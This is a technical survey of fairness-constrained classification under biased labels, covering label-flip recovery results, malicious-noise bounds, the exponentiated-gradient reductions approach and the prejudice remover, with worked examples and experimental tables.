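Reweighing can fail because it relies entirely on the overall ratio of positives to negatives. Suppose η = 0, a quarter of B is qualified, recruiters mislabel half of the qualified members, and two thirds of the unqualified members are missing. A quarter of B's remaining records are still positive because the two defects cancel, so Z = 1 and reweighing changes nothing. But half the labels of B's qualified members are wrong, so selecting them all and rejecting them all give the same training error. Equal opportunity breaks the tie in favor of selecting them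 because A's labels are correct. Reweighing also treats a real difference in base rates as bias, and would increase the weight of B's positives to remove it.

### Demographic parity under pure label flips

Blum and Stangl call demographic parity inadequate and leave it out of their summary table. In their counterexample, η = 0, half of B is qualified, and half of those qualified members are missing from the data. The Bayes-optimal rule then selects a third of B's remaining records and half of A's, which violates parity. This argument depends on missing records, and although Blum and Stangl say that parity has similar limitations when labels flip, they give no separate example.

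A short calculation shows that it does not. Flipping a label removes nobody, so the Bayes-optimal rule still selects the share s of each group and satisfies parity on the biased records. For any given selection rate, a rule makes the fewest recorded errors by taking strong files first. The errors again change linearly on either side of the Bayes-optimal rule, which leaves the same two rivals as before, selecting nobody and selecting everybody. Demographic parity therefore recovers the right rule exactly when equal opportunity does:

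1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η)

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give a general condition for demographic parity that reduces to this inequality when no one is missing from the data. They say their theorem also covers missing people, but their proof assumes that the bias leaves each group's selection rate unchanged, and omissions that depend on the label change it. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, the theorem implies recovery even though the Bayes-optimal rule fails the parity test.

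Unequal base rates are another obstacle because the Bayes-optimal rule then generally selects different shares of the two groups. Its true positive rates also differ between the groups unless η = 0, which violates equal opportunity. With η = 0.2, for example, a rule that selects strong files has a true positive rate of 80% in a group where half the files are strong, and 63% in a group where 30% are.

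With equal base rates, the interventions compare as follows:

| Intervention | Qualified members of B missing | Labels flipped | Both defects, with unqualified members possibly missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Recovers if B is small enough or η low enough | Recovers if 1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η) | Recovers under Theorem 4.1 |
| Equalized odds | Same condition as equal opportunity | Fails | Fails |
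| Demographic parity | Fails | Same condition as equal opportunity | Fails in general |
| Reweighing | Recovers | Recovers | Can fail |

The entry for demographic parity under flipped labels comes from the calculation above and differs from Blum and Stangl's verdict.

### Beyond strong and weak files

Exact recovery depends heavily on the assumption that applicants come in two kinds. Sharma and Deshpande explain why by describing each classifier as a pair of cut-offs, one per group, on the true probability that a person is qualified. Label flips multiply this probability by 1 − ν in the records, which keeps people in the same order but raises the cut-off that training produces. In Blum and Stangl's model, nobody has a probability between η and 1 − η, so a cut-off can move anywhere in that gap without changing any decision.

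Real scores usually have no such gap. Suppose both groups have the same continuous distribution of true probabilities, and the right cut-off is 0.5 for everyone. Unconstrained training on flipped labels raises B's cut-off to 1/[2(1 − ν)]. Under equal opportunity or demographic parity, both groups get a cut-off of 1/[2(1 − rν)]. With ν = 0.25 and r = 0.2, the constraint lowers B's cut-off from 0.67 to 0.53 and raises A's from 0.50 to 0.53. This removes most of the distortion. The remaining error fits Liao and Naghizadeh's finding that label errors raise both cut-offs when a constraint links them.

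Sharma and Deshpande try to relax the two-kinds assumption in several ways. They first let the randomness of the true labels follow the Massart model, with η as its upper limit. Theorem 4.1's inequalities still suffice for recovery, but only if the Bayes-optimal rule satisfies equal opportunity on clean data. The paper derives that property from equal base rates and equal selection rates, but these don't guarantee it. Suppose half of each group has strong files, and files predict qualification perfectly in A but with 20% error in B. The Bayes-optimal rule selects the people with strong files, so both groups have a base rate and a selection rate of 50%, but the true positive rate is 100% in A and 80% in B.

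Another of their theorems concerns arbitrary distributions and classifiers that may abstain at a cost. The best such classifier decides the clear cases and abstains on people whose probability is near one half. The theorem says that, if this classifier satisfies equal opportunity, constrained training on biased data agrees with it on every clear case. A counterexample shows that this can fail even before anyone corrupts the data. Let the cost of abstaining be 0.1, so that the classifier abstains on probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9:

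| | Members | Qualified | Best classifier with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear positives | 1,900 | 1,805 | Selects |
| A, uncertain | 180 | 152 | Abstains |
| A, clear negatives | 1,720 | 0 | Rejects |
| B, clear positives | 100 | 95 | Selects |
| B, clear negatives | 100 | 8 | Rejects |

The classifier selects 92.2% of the qualified people in each group. A learner that cannot abstain must either select or reject A's uncertain cases. If it agrees with the classifier on all clear cases and keeps the true positive rates equal, it has to reject them, and it makes 260 errors in total. If it selects them along with all of B, it makes only 220. Because B is so small, the learner makes fewer errors by accepting 92 unqualified members of B, so the theorem's conclusion is false.

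The most general result holds for any family of candidate rules. It assumes that the best rule in the family satisfies equal opportunity and stays the best when label probabilities are distorted by up to ε. If no one is missing from the records, the conditions reduce to rν ≤ ε. A rule that tolerates distortions of 5% can thus withstand a flip rate of 25% in a group that makes up a fifth of the population. The factor r appears because, as before, A's correct labels dilute B's wrong ones. However, a developer cannot check the assumption from the biased records, because it concerns the clean distribution.

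Sharma and Deshpande also consider bias that recurs, as when one biased stage of a hiring process feeds another. If each of t rounds flips a share ν of B's remaining positives, the total flip rate is 1 − (1 − ν)^t. When r = 0.5, η = 0.3 and each round flips 10%, equal opportunity recovers the right rule after eight rounds but not after nine.

### Malicious noise

Random flips are a favourable case. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, study an adversary who controls a random share α of the training examples and can replace them entirely, including features, group and label. The adversary knows the learning algorithm and the true distribution. For demographic parity, they construct problems in which any learner, with probability at least one half, ends up worse than the best available classifier by at least:

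min{α/(1 − α), 2r(1 − r)} in error, and min{α/[2r(1 − r)(1 − α)], 1} in the gap between selection rates

The loss of fairness grows as the smaller group shrinks. With 1% of the data corrupted (α = 1%), the extra gap is at least 2 percentage points if the groups are equal in size, 5.6 points if one makes up 10% of the population, and 51 points if it makes up 1%. For equal opportunity, the loss depends instead on how many members of the smaller group are qualified. If qualified members of B are 4% of all applicants, corrupting 1% of the data can add almost 13 points to the gap in true positive rates.

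The proof uses two possible populations that differ only in two rare kinds of case, and two candidate classifiers, each more accurate and fairer than the other in one of the populations. The adversary inserts copies of the rare cases with group and label swapped until both populations produce identical data, so the learner cannot identify the population, even with more data. In a variant, both classifiers are equally accurate, so the adversary can cause unfairness that checking accuracy would not reveal.

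These results apply to every learning algorithm, including pre-processing and post-processing methods, but not to every set of candidate classifiers. Some sets include a classifier that selects nobody, which is always perfectly fair but useless. Konstantinov and Lampert also show that, given enough data, a learner that minimises error plus a penalty for unfairness does no worse than these bounds, up to a constant factor.

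Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reply that randomised classifiers can limit the damage to accuracy. With some probability, their classifier ignores the original rule and gives a random answer instead, and the probability can differ between groups. They require fairness on the corrupted data and measure the loss of accuracy on clean data, compared with the best fair rule. They assume that the original set contains at least one fair rule and that qualified people are not too rare in either group. The loss an adversary can force depends on the constraint:

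| Constraint | Worst loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Proportional to α |
| Calibration in each group | At most proportional to α |
| Equal opportunity | Proportional to √α |
| Equalized odds | Constant, however small α is |
| Predictive parity | Constant, however small α is |

Calibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. The calibration result assumes that the learner can adjust its probability categories after the attack. Predictive parity requires the selected people in each group to be equally likely to be qualified. The constant losses arise when the smaller group is about as rare as the corrupted examples.

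Demographic parity does well because, although the adversary can easily distort a small group's selection rate, correcting for this affects few people. With α = 1% and B at 1% of the population, the adversary can shift B's measured selection rate by about 50 percentage points, but randomising B's decisions to compensate affects only that 1% of people. In general, the total loss is at most 2α/(1 − α).

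Under equal opportunity, the learner may have to change its decisions about the larger group. Suppose again that α is 1%, but B makes up 10% of the population, half of each group is qualified, and a perfect classifier exists. The adversary adds examples that look like B's unqualified members but carry positive labels. The perfect classifier then has a measured true positive rate of 83% in B and 100% in A. To equalize these rates, the learner can either accept B's unqualified members, which adds 5 percentage points to the error rate, or reject 17% of A's qualified members, which adds about 7.6.

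For equalized odds, the adversary adds a copy of every member of a tiny group B with the opposite label. No classifier can then distinguish B's recorded positives from its recorded negatives, so every classifier has equal measured true and false positive rates on B. The constraint requires these rates to be equal on group A too, which makes half the decisions on A wrong if half the group is qualified.

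The two papers measure different things, so the reply does not overturn the earlier result. Blum and colleagues describe that result as a constant loss of accuracy, but the loss in Konstantinov and Lampert's theorems is at most about α. The unfairness on clean data becomes constant when the smaller group is very rare, and randomisation does not prevent this. For example, suppose B and the corrupted examples are each 1% of the data, and the best rule selects half of each group. If the adversary adds members of B whom this rule selects, the rule's measured selection rate in B rises to 75%. The randomised classifier restores the measured rate to 50% by rejecting a third of the members of B whom the rule selects. On clean data it then selects 33% of B and 50% of A. Overall accuracy hardly changes because B is so small.

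### Noise in what the classifier observes

By the data-processing inequality, adding noise to the information a classifier uses to make a decision cannot reduce the lowest achievable error. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) proves that this also holds when the decision must satisfy a fairness constraint. The theorem is about noise in that information, not in the training labels. It is consistent with Blum and Stangl's result that a constraint can improve accuracy, because van Rooyen's decision-maker knows the true distribution and minimises the true error, so there is no biased training objective to correct.

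His main example compares two noisy tests of whether an applicant is qualified. The two groups are equal in size, and half of each is qualified. One test is wrong with probability ε for everyone. The other is always right for group A and wrong with probability 2ε for group B. A decision-maker who sees the test result but not the applicant's group has an error rate of ε with either test. Equalized odds changes nothing for the first test. For the second, it forces the decision-maker to ignore the result, and the error rate rises to 50%, however small ε is.

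Let a be the chance of selecting someone with a negative test result and b the chance of selecting someone with a positive one. The false positive rate is a in group A and (1 − 2ε)a + 2εb in group B. The two rates are equal only if a = b, which makes the decision independent of the test.

The collapse depends on requiring exact equality from a rule that cannot use group membership. With ε = 1%, a decision-maker who knew the group could satisfy equalized odds with an error rate of 2% by reversing 2% of A's results. If the group were unknown but a gap of two percentage points were allowed, the decision-maker could follow the test unchanged and keep the error rate at 1%.

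## The reductions approach with exponentiated gradient and grid search

Blum and Stangl's theorem assumes a learner that can minimise errors on the recorded labels under a fairness constraint, but standard learning algorithms have no setting for such a constraint. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) shows how to impose one through a series of ordinary training runs on weighted examples. The runs can fit a logistic regression, decision trees or a neural network. The developer needs to know people's group membership during training, but the finished classifier can work without it.

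### Constraints and prices

The method works for any definition of fairness that compares average predictions over fixed sets of training examples. For equal opportunity, these are the recorded positives in group A, those in group B, and the two combined. If TPR without a subscript is the rate for the combined set, each group z has two conditions:

TPR_z − TPR ≤ d and TPR − TPR_z ≤ d

The slack d is the deviation the developer will tolerate. Each group's rate must lie within d of the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to 2d, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on fairness tools, points out. Equalized odds adds the same conditions for false positive rates, and demographic parity applies the conditions to everyone in each group. Predictive parity does not fit this form because it averages over the people selected, and that set changes with the classifier.

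Agarwal and colleagues search over randomised classifiers, which draw one rule from a weighted collection for each decision. The error rate and true positive rate of such a mixture are the weighted averages of its members' rates. The problem is therefore linear in the weights, which makes it much easier to solve than a search for a single rule.

The next step puts a price λ on each condition and adds the cost of any violation to the error rate. The result is called the Lagrangian:

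L = error rate + Σ λₖ(violationₖ − d)

Here violationₖ is the left-hand side of condition k. The right multipliers can be found by treating the problem as a game between two players. One chooses a classifier to make L small, and the other sets the multipliers, whose total is capped at C, to make L large. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. If C is large, the equilibrium classifier is close to the most accurate one that satisfies the conditions.

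The exponentiated gradient algorithm approaches this equilibrium in rounds. It keeps a running score θₖ for each condition, starting at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. Set the prices to λₖ = C·exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ)).
2. Train the classifier that minimises L at those prices.
3. Add to each θₖ the step size times (violationₖ − d), so that conditions the new classifier violates become more expensive.
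4. Average all the classifiers and all the prices so far, and stop if neither player could improve on these averages by more than a threshold τ.

The output is a mixture in which every round's classifier has equal weight. Step 2 is the ordinary training run. At fixed prices, L is a sum over training examples, so each example has one cost for selecting that person and another for rejecting them. The difference between the two costs is the example's weight. For equal opportunity, a recorded negative costs 1 if selected and 0 if rejected, whatever the prices. A recorded positive costs 1 if rejected, and if selected it costs:

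λ_z/p_z − (λ_A + λ_B)/p

In this formula, λ_z is the penalty weight on group z's rate being too high minus the penalty weight on its being too low. p is the share of all training examples that are recorded positives, and p_z is the share of all training examples that are recorded positives and belong to group z. Dividing by p_z gives each recorded positive more influence when its group has few of them.

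### A worked round

The 900 applicants from the previous section show the algorithm at work on biased labels. Recruiters recorded half of B's qualified applicants as unqualified, leaving 300 recorded positives in A and 75 in B. Let d = 0, C = 1 and the step size be 1. In the first round all four prices equal 0.2 and cancel out, so the algorithm trains an ordinary classifier. It selects A's strong files and nobody from B. The recorded true positive rate is 80% in A, zero in B and 64% overall, which gives these new prices:

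| Condition | Violation | Price in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's rate is too high | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| A's rate is too low | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| B's rate is too high | −0.64 | 0.10 |
| B's rate is too low | 0.64 | 0.35 |

Selecting a recorded positive from B now costs −2.55, which is a reward, while selecting one from A costs 0.64. The applicants with strong files enter the second round as follows:

| Applicants with strong files | Number | Cost of rejecting | Cost of selecting | Weight |
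|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 240 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 for selecting |
| A, unqualified | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 for rejecting |
| B, qualified and recorded correctly | 60 | 1 | −2.55 | 3.55 for selecting |
| B, qualified but recorded as unqualified | 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 for rejecting |
| B, unqualified | 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 for rejecting |

In B, the weight for selecting strong files is now 213, against 90 for rejecting them, so the new classifier selects them. It still selects A's strong files, by 87 to 60, and rejects weak files in both groups, so it matches the Bayes-optimal rule.

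This correction comes entirely from reweighting the applicants still labeled positive. The weight of those in B more than triples, while the weight of those in A falls by almost two thirds. The 60 mislabeled applicants contribute nothing, because the algorithm leaves them out when it measures B's true positive rate and still counts selecting any of them as an error.

The second classifier satisfies the constraint exactly, so the Lagrange multipliers stay the same and every later round returns the same classifier. With τ = 0.01, the algorithm stops after 48 rounds. The biased classifier from the first round remains in the mixture and makes about 2% of the decisions.

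A step size that is too large can make the result less accurate. If C = 2 and the step size is still 1, the second round overshoots, selecting B's strong files and rejecting everyone in A. The third round returns to the first round's multipliers, and the two biased classifiers alternate forever. Their mixture is perfectly fair on the records, but it averages 300 recorded errors instead of 225. Halving the step size fixes the problem.

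### The guarantee

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with a suitable step size, the algorithm stops after at most 16C²·log(2m + 1)/τ² rounds for demographic parity with m groups. The bound is the same for equal opportunity, which has the same number of conditions. In the example, the bound is about 257,000 rounds, so the worst case can be far from the typical one.

They also showed that the mixture's error rate exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most 2τ plus a sampling error, and that the mixture violates each condition by at most (1 + 2τ)/C more than allowed, plus a sampling error. A cap of C = 1, as in the worked round, therefore guarantees nothing about fairness, although the result there happened to be good. A cap of C = 20 limits the excess violation to about five percentage points, plus the sampling error.

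These guarantees apply to the distribution that produced the training data. If recruiters mislabeled people, "error" means disagreement with the recruiters' labels, and "fair" means fair according to those labels. More data and more rounds bring the classifier closer to the best fair rule for the recruiters' labels, but that rule may not be good for the true labels.

Label flips also make the fairness estimate less precise. For most families of classifiers, the sampling error in a group's true positive rate shrinks with the square root of its number of recorded positives. If half of B's positives flip to negatives, the error bound for B grows by about 41%.

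### Grid search

A randomised classifier may treat two identical applicants differently, which an employer might find hard to defend. Grid search, the second algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues, returns a single deterministic classifier. The developer chooses a range of weights for the fairness constraints in advance, trains one classifier for each, and picks the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness.

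With two groups, equal opportunity needs only one number, the extra weight g on each of B's recorded positives. A's recorded positives lose the same total weight, or g/4 each in the example. Training selects B's strong files once g exceeds 0.5 and keeps A's strong files until g reaches 3. Any g between 0.5 and 3 yields the Bayes-optimal rule.

The 1,000-person example, where equal opportunity fails, has no such range. Half the applicants belong to B, η is 0.4, and recruiters again mislabel half of B's qualified members. Training selects B's strong files only if g is above 1.33 and A's only if g is below 0.67. A finer grid or a longer run of exponentiated gradient would not help, because no Lagrange multipliers make the right rule optimal on these records.

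The developer uses the recorded labels again to choose among the candidates. In the 900-person example, the biased classifier makes fewer errors against those labels than the Bayes-optimal rule does, so a developer who gives too much weight to measured accuracy will pick the biased classifier.

Grid search becomes impractical with many groups. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of the Adult census data with four groups, for which the grid would have needed three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds. With two groups, grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but its test results closely matched those of exponentiated gradient. It also needs less memory, because exponentiated gradient must store every classifier in its mixture. For this reason, *FIFA* (2022), which combines both algorithms with a training method for imbalanced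 data, recommends grid search for large models.

Grid search cannot find some solutions because it returns a deterministic rule. Under equalized odds, the best rule for the 900 applicants accepts a random share of some kinds of file. Exponentiated gradient can approximate this rule with a mixture of classifiers, but no deterministic rule that uses only the group and the kind of file can approximate it.

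### Where wrong labels enter

Wrong labels affect both algorithms through the error costs and, except under demographic parity, through the constraint estimates. The three criteria therefore treat B's mislabeled positives differently:

| Criterion | B's surviving positives | B's positives recorded as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Cheaper to select | Cheaper to select, by the same amount |
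| Equal opportunity | Cheaper to select | Cost of selecting stays at 1 |
| Equalized odds | Cheaper to select | More expensive once B's measured false positive rate is too high |

The entries describe the rewards when B's selection rate or true positive rate is too low. Demographic parity rewards selecting anyone in B, so the mislabeled applicants benefit too. In the 900-person example, a reward of 0.2 per person is enough for training to select B's strong files. But the reward also applies to B's unqualified applicants, and above 0.8 training starts to select weak files as well.

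Under equalized odds, the mislabeled applicants undermine the correction. Selecting them raises B's measured false positive rate above A's, and the algorithm then increases the penalty for selecting B's recorded negatives, including the 60 qualified applicants with strong files.

### Noise in the women's labels

Wang and colleagues tested the reductions approach on the Adult data. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random and left the men's unchanged. They then trained one classifier with no fairness constraint and one that had to equalise true positive rates:

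| | Women, no constraint | Women, equal TPR | Men, no constraint | Men, equal TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.12% | 96.44% | 92.40% | 98.26% |
| False positive rate | 53.35% | 78.11% | 46.81% | 84.32% |
| Accuracy | 91.62% | 88.32% | 80.39% | 72.97% |

The accuracy figures fit the other rows only if "positive" means an income of $50,000 or less. On that reading, the unconstrained classifier correctly identified 53% of high-earning men and the constrained one only 16%. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women in the data are high earners. A rule that predicted a low income for everyone would classify about 70% of the men correctly, slightly fewer than the constrained classifier, and about 89% of the women, slightly more than the constrained classifier.

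Wang and colleagues present this as an illustration of their Theorem 1. The direction of the result fits the theorem, but the theorem does not explain the size of the loss. So few women are high earners that only about 5% of the women recorded as positive were mislabeled. By the mixture formula from earlier, the unconstrained classifier's true positive rates on the recorded labels already differed by only about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.7 for the constrained classifier. A small adjustment could have closed the unconstrained classifier's gap, so the constraint did not require such a large loss. The algorithm's settings or an unusual run may have contributed, and Wang and colleagues do not report how much the result varies between runs.

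Another of their experiments suggests that the case study's result is unusually bad. With the same 30% noise in the women's labels, training under equalized odds gave an overall accuracy of 81.4%, compared with 83.8% with correct labels. The case study's constrained classifier is about 78% accurate overall, even though its constraint is weaker. Under equalized odds, fairness suffered more than accuracy. The largest gap in true or false positive rates was 0.5 percentage points with correct labels, 3.9 points with 10% noise and 7.2 points with 30% noise.

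Wang and colleagues also corrupted the labels of every group in several datasets, using the reductions approach with equalized odds throughout. "Gap" again means the largest difference in true or false positive rates, in percentage points:

| Data | Groups | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, corrupted labels | Gap, correct labels | Gap, corrupted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 83.8% | 76.1% | 0.5 | 8.4 |
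| COMPAS, arrests | 2 | 65.2% | 60.7% | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, arrests | 4 | 66.0% | 53.7% | 5.9 | 12.9 |
| COMPAS, violent crime | 4 | 60.2% | 52.2% | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| German credit | 2 | 74.5% | 70.5% | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Law school | 2 | 90.7% | 90.2% | 0.6 | 2.7 |

Corrupting the labels reduced accuracy and widened the gap in every case. But the noise was severe. In the Adult data, the two flip rates for men added up to 0.9, and labels carry no information when the sum is 1. These results show how much wrong labels harm a constrained classifier, but not whether the constraint increased or reduced the harm, because no unconstrained classifier was trained on the same labels.

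The reductions approach also helps explain why, in Liao and Naghizadeh's experiments on the same data, equal opportunity held up much better under missing positive labels than under false ones. The constraint is computed on the examples labelled positive, so a missing label only shrinks that set, while a false one adds an example that gets the same weight as a real positive.

### Random and deliberate corruption

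In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained logistic regression on COMPAS and Adult, with and without an equalized odds constraint, after adding examples equal to 10% of the clean training set. In one condition, they drew the added examples at random and flipped their labels. In another, an adversary chose which examples to add and which labels to flip. The constrained classifiers used the reductions approach with a loose tolerance of 0.1 or a strict one of 0.01.

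Each cell below gives accuracy on clean test data, followed by the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, in percentage points. The rows for adversarial labels combine the lowest accuracy and the largest gap from several versions of the attack:

| Data and added examples | No constraint | Loose tolerance | Strict tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, none | 94.3%, 7 | 94.3%, 7 | 93.8%, 4 |
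| Adult, random flips | 93.3%, 8 | 91.0%, 10 | 89.2%, 24 |
| Adult, adversarial labels | 89.3%, 6 | 85.5%, 18 | 80.9%, 23 |
| COMPAS, none | 93.7%, 21 | 94.0%, 11 | 93.5%, 6 |
| COMPAS, random flips | 94.0%, 23 | 92.8%, 9 | 90.8%, 7 |
| COMPAS, adversarial labels | 84.8%, 28 | 76.3%, 28 | 71.0%, 39 |

The stricter the constraint, the more accuracy the classifiers lost. On Adult, random flips alone made the strictly constrained classifier three times as unfair as the unconstrained one, probably because there are few high-earning women. The clean training set has about 400, and the flips mislabel roughly 420 low-earning women as high earners. About half of the women recorded as high earners are then mislabeled, compared with about a fifth of the men. Noise that ignores group membership can therefore distort the recorded positives much more in one group than in another, and equalized odds constrains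 rates computed from these distorted labels.

Random flips seem almost harmless on COMPAS partly because of the experiment's design. Chang and colleagues first removed the examples that were hardest for a trained model to predict, which were 40% of COMPAS and 10% of Adult. This raised logistic regression's accuracy on COMPAS from about 67% to 94%. They then put the hard examples into the pool from which they drew the additions. Hard examples made up 80% of the pool for COMPAS but only about 18% for Adult. Flipping the label of an example that contradicts the general pattern usually makes it fit the pattern, so many of the COMPAS flips did little damage. The Adult results are therefore better evidence about random label errors, though removing the hard examples made both datasets cleaner than real ones.

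Under deliberate corruption, the difference between constrained and unconstrained training was larger. The most damaging examples added to COMPAS fell mostly in the smallest combination of group and label. An unconstrained classifier got almost all of these examples wrong and lost little accuracy elsewhere. The strictly constrained classifier got about 20% of them right, but this made it less accurate on the clean data. As the worked round shows, the reductions approach gives an example more influence when its group has few examples with the same label. The majority group lost the most accuracy because the classifier had to bring that group's error rates into line with the minority's distorted rates.

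Even when the adversary could only choose which correctly labeled examples to add, the strictly constrained classifier's accuracy on COMPAS fell to 73.1% and its gap rose to 37 points. Chang and colleagues found that a post-processing method that enforces equalized odds exactly was also vulnerable, which suggests that the weakness lies more in equalized odds itself than in the reductions approach. Their experiments did not test equal opportunity, for which the theory predicts better results when only one group's positive labels are flipped.

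### Later versions

*Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) adapts the reductions approach to cases where privacy protections limit access to people's group membership. The adaptation addresses uncertainty about the group attribute but still takes the labels as given. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with more than two possible labels, using a loss function designed for the weighted training runs.

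The algorithm in *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) also allows more than two labels and can enforce several definitions of fairness at once. In each round, it scores every possible label for each training example, then trains on the label with the highest score, which may differ from the recorded one. Boubekraoui and colleagues prove that the mixture still approaches the equilibrium, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

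The tests of the algorithm covered seven datasets with several labels and three with two labels. On the Adult data, the original algorithm with demographic parity made the classifier less fair by two other measures that depend on the labels. A version that combined demographic parity with equalized odds improved all three measures on every two-label dataset.

None of these experiments used deliberately corrupted labels. Boubekraoui and colleagues varied the datasets, tolerance, step size and underlying classifier, but always measured accuracy and fairness against the recorded labels.

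## The prejudice remover and other fairness penalties

The exponentiated gradient algorithm adjusts the weights it places on unfairness until the classifier comes close to a fairness limit. With a fairness penalty, the developer instead sets one weight before training. Training then settles on a classifier where making it fairer would increase the prediction loss more than it would reduce the weighted penalty. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) introduced the prejudice remover.

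Kamishima and colleagues distinguished three causes of unfairness. Prejudice is a statistical dependence between group membership and the prediction or other features. Underestimation occurs when a model has too little data to converge. Negative legacy is unfair sampling or labeling, as when a bank has turned down people it should have approved. They considered unfair labels hard to detect or correct without extra information, such as a small set of fairly labeled examples. They therefore designed the prejudice remover to reduce only indirect prejudice, the dependence between group and prediction, and not to correct label bias.

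### The objective

The prejudice remover is a logistic regression with a separate weight vector w for each group. For a person in group z with features x, the predicted probability of a positive label is:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_z·x))

The prejudice index is the mutual information between prediction and group:

PI = Σ P(ŷ, z) · ln[P(ŷ, z) / (P(ŷ)P(z))]

The sum runs over both predictions and all groups, and it is zero when the prediction reveals nothing about the group. Training minimises:

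−log-likelihood + κR + (λ/2) · (sum of squared weights)

The log-likelihood measures how well the probabilities fit the recorded labels. R is the prejudice index times the number of training examples, and κ sets the strength of this penalty. The last term, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights.

An exact calculation of P(ŷ | z) would require a sum over every possible set of features. Kamishima and colleagues use averages over the training examples instead. Let m_z be the average predicted probability in group z, m the average over everyone, and n_z the size of the group. The penalty then becomes:

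R = Σ n_z · [m_z ln(m_z/m) + (1 − m_z) ln((1 − m_z)/(1 − m))]

This formula contains no labels. With two groups of fixed size, the penalty depends only on each group's average prediction, so wrong labels affect the objective only through the likelihood.

The penalty is convex in the average predictions, but the predictions are an S-shaped function of the weights. The full objective is therefore not convex, and a search can stop at a local minimum. Kamishima and colleagues start from an ordinary logistic regression for each group and improve it step by step. When the labels are biased, this starting model already fits the errors. On synthetic data, their results became unstable once κ exceeded 200. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023) also observed instability after injecting label bias, and local minima may contribute to it.

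The original experiment used 16,281 records from the Adult census data, with gender as the group:

| | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 85.1% | 18.9 |
| κ = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 |
| κ = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 |
| κ = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 |

About 24% of the people had high incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been about 76% accurate. At κ = 30, the classifier was barely more accurate than that. An earlier method based on naive Bayes almost eliminated the gap and was 81.3% accurate. The fairness toolkit AIF360 (2018) includes a modified version of the 2012 code with κ set to 1 by default, which is weak by the standard of this experiment.

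### A worked example with flipped labels

Suppose 600 applicants belong to group A and 300 to group B. In both groups, the applicants' true chances of being qualified are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so both base rates are 50%, and the best rule selects the stronger half of each group. Recruiters record 40% of B's qualified applicants as unqualified, so a member of B with a true chance p has a recorded chance of only 0.6p. Assume the model can fit any such pattern, and ignore the L2 term.

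Without a penalty, the average prediction is 0.5 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.433 overall. The prejudice index is:

PI = ⅔ × 0.0090 + ⅓ × 0.0376 = 0.0185

It would be zero with correct labels. The model selects applicants whose predicted probability exceeds one half, which means 50% of A but only 17% of B. Raising κ has these effects:

| κ | Selected in A | Selected in B | Prejudice index | Error rate, recorded labels | Error rate, clean labels |
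|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% | 0.0185 | 26.1% | 28.7% |
| 1 | 46% | 30% | 0.0058 | 26.6% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 43% | 40% | 0.0008 | 27.5% | 25.7% |
| 10 | 42% | 42% | 0.0002 | 27.8% | 25.6% |
| Without limit | 41% | 45% | 0 | 28.2% | 25.6% |

The penalty removes most of the error that the biased labels added, since the best possible error rate on clean labels is 25.0%. This fits the earlier finding that demographic parity can correct one-sided label flips when base rates are equal. But the error rate on the recorded labels rises as κ increases, so a developer who chose κ by accuracy on those labels would set it to zero.

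We can't tell from the training data whether the penalty helps, because the data would look the same if the labels were correct and B's applicants really had chances of 0.6p. In that case, raising κ would increase the true error rate from 26.1% to 28.2%.

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) found a similar reversal in data on 856 school students. Their benchmark, *ABCFair*, includes the prejudice remover and two newer penalties. They trained classifiers on people's guesses about how the students would perform, then tested the classifiers against both the guesses and the actual results. Greater fairness lowered accuracy on the guesses but raised it on the actual results.

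### What κ can and cannot change

At the minimum of the objective, the prediction q for applicants with the same features satisfies:

q = y + κ · [logit(m) − logit(m_z)] · q(1 − q)

Here y is the share of those applicants with a positive label on record, and logit(t) = ln(t/(1 − t)). The second term is the shift away from the recorded labels that the penalty causes. It shrinks as the group's average approaches the overall average, so with a finite κ some gap must remain to maintain the shift. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) describes the same trade-off for a demographic parity penalty. As the penalty's weight grows, the best decision moves from the one ordinary training would choose towards the one the penalty alone would choose.

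Even with an unlimited κ, the wrong labels still determine the level at which the two groups' average predicted probabilities meet. In the example this is 44%, below the true base rate of 50%, and the share of A selected falls to 41%. The share of B selected is higher because the penalty equalises average probabilities and ignores the cut-off of one half. B's predictions never exceed 0.73 while A's go up to 1, so more of B's predictions must be above one half for the averages to match.

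The classifier also determines who gets selected within each group. Each group has its own weights, so the likelihood fits B's weights to B's labels alone, including any pattern in those labels' errors. The penalty connects the groups only through their averages.

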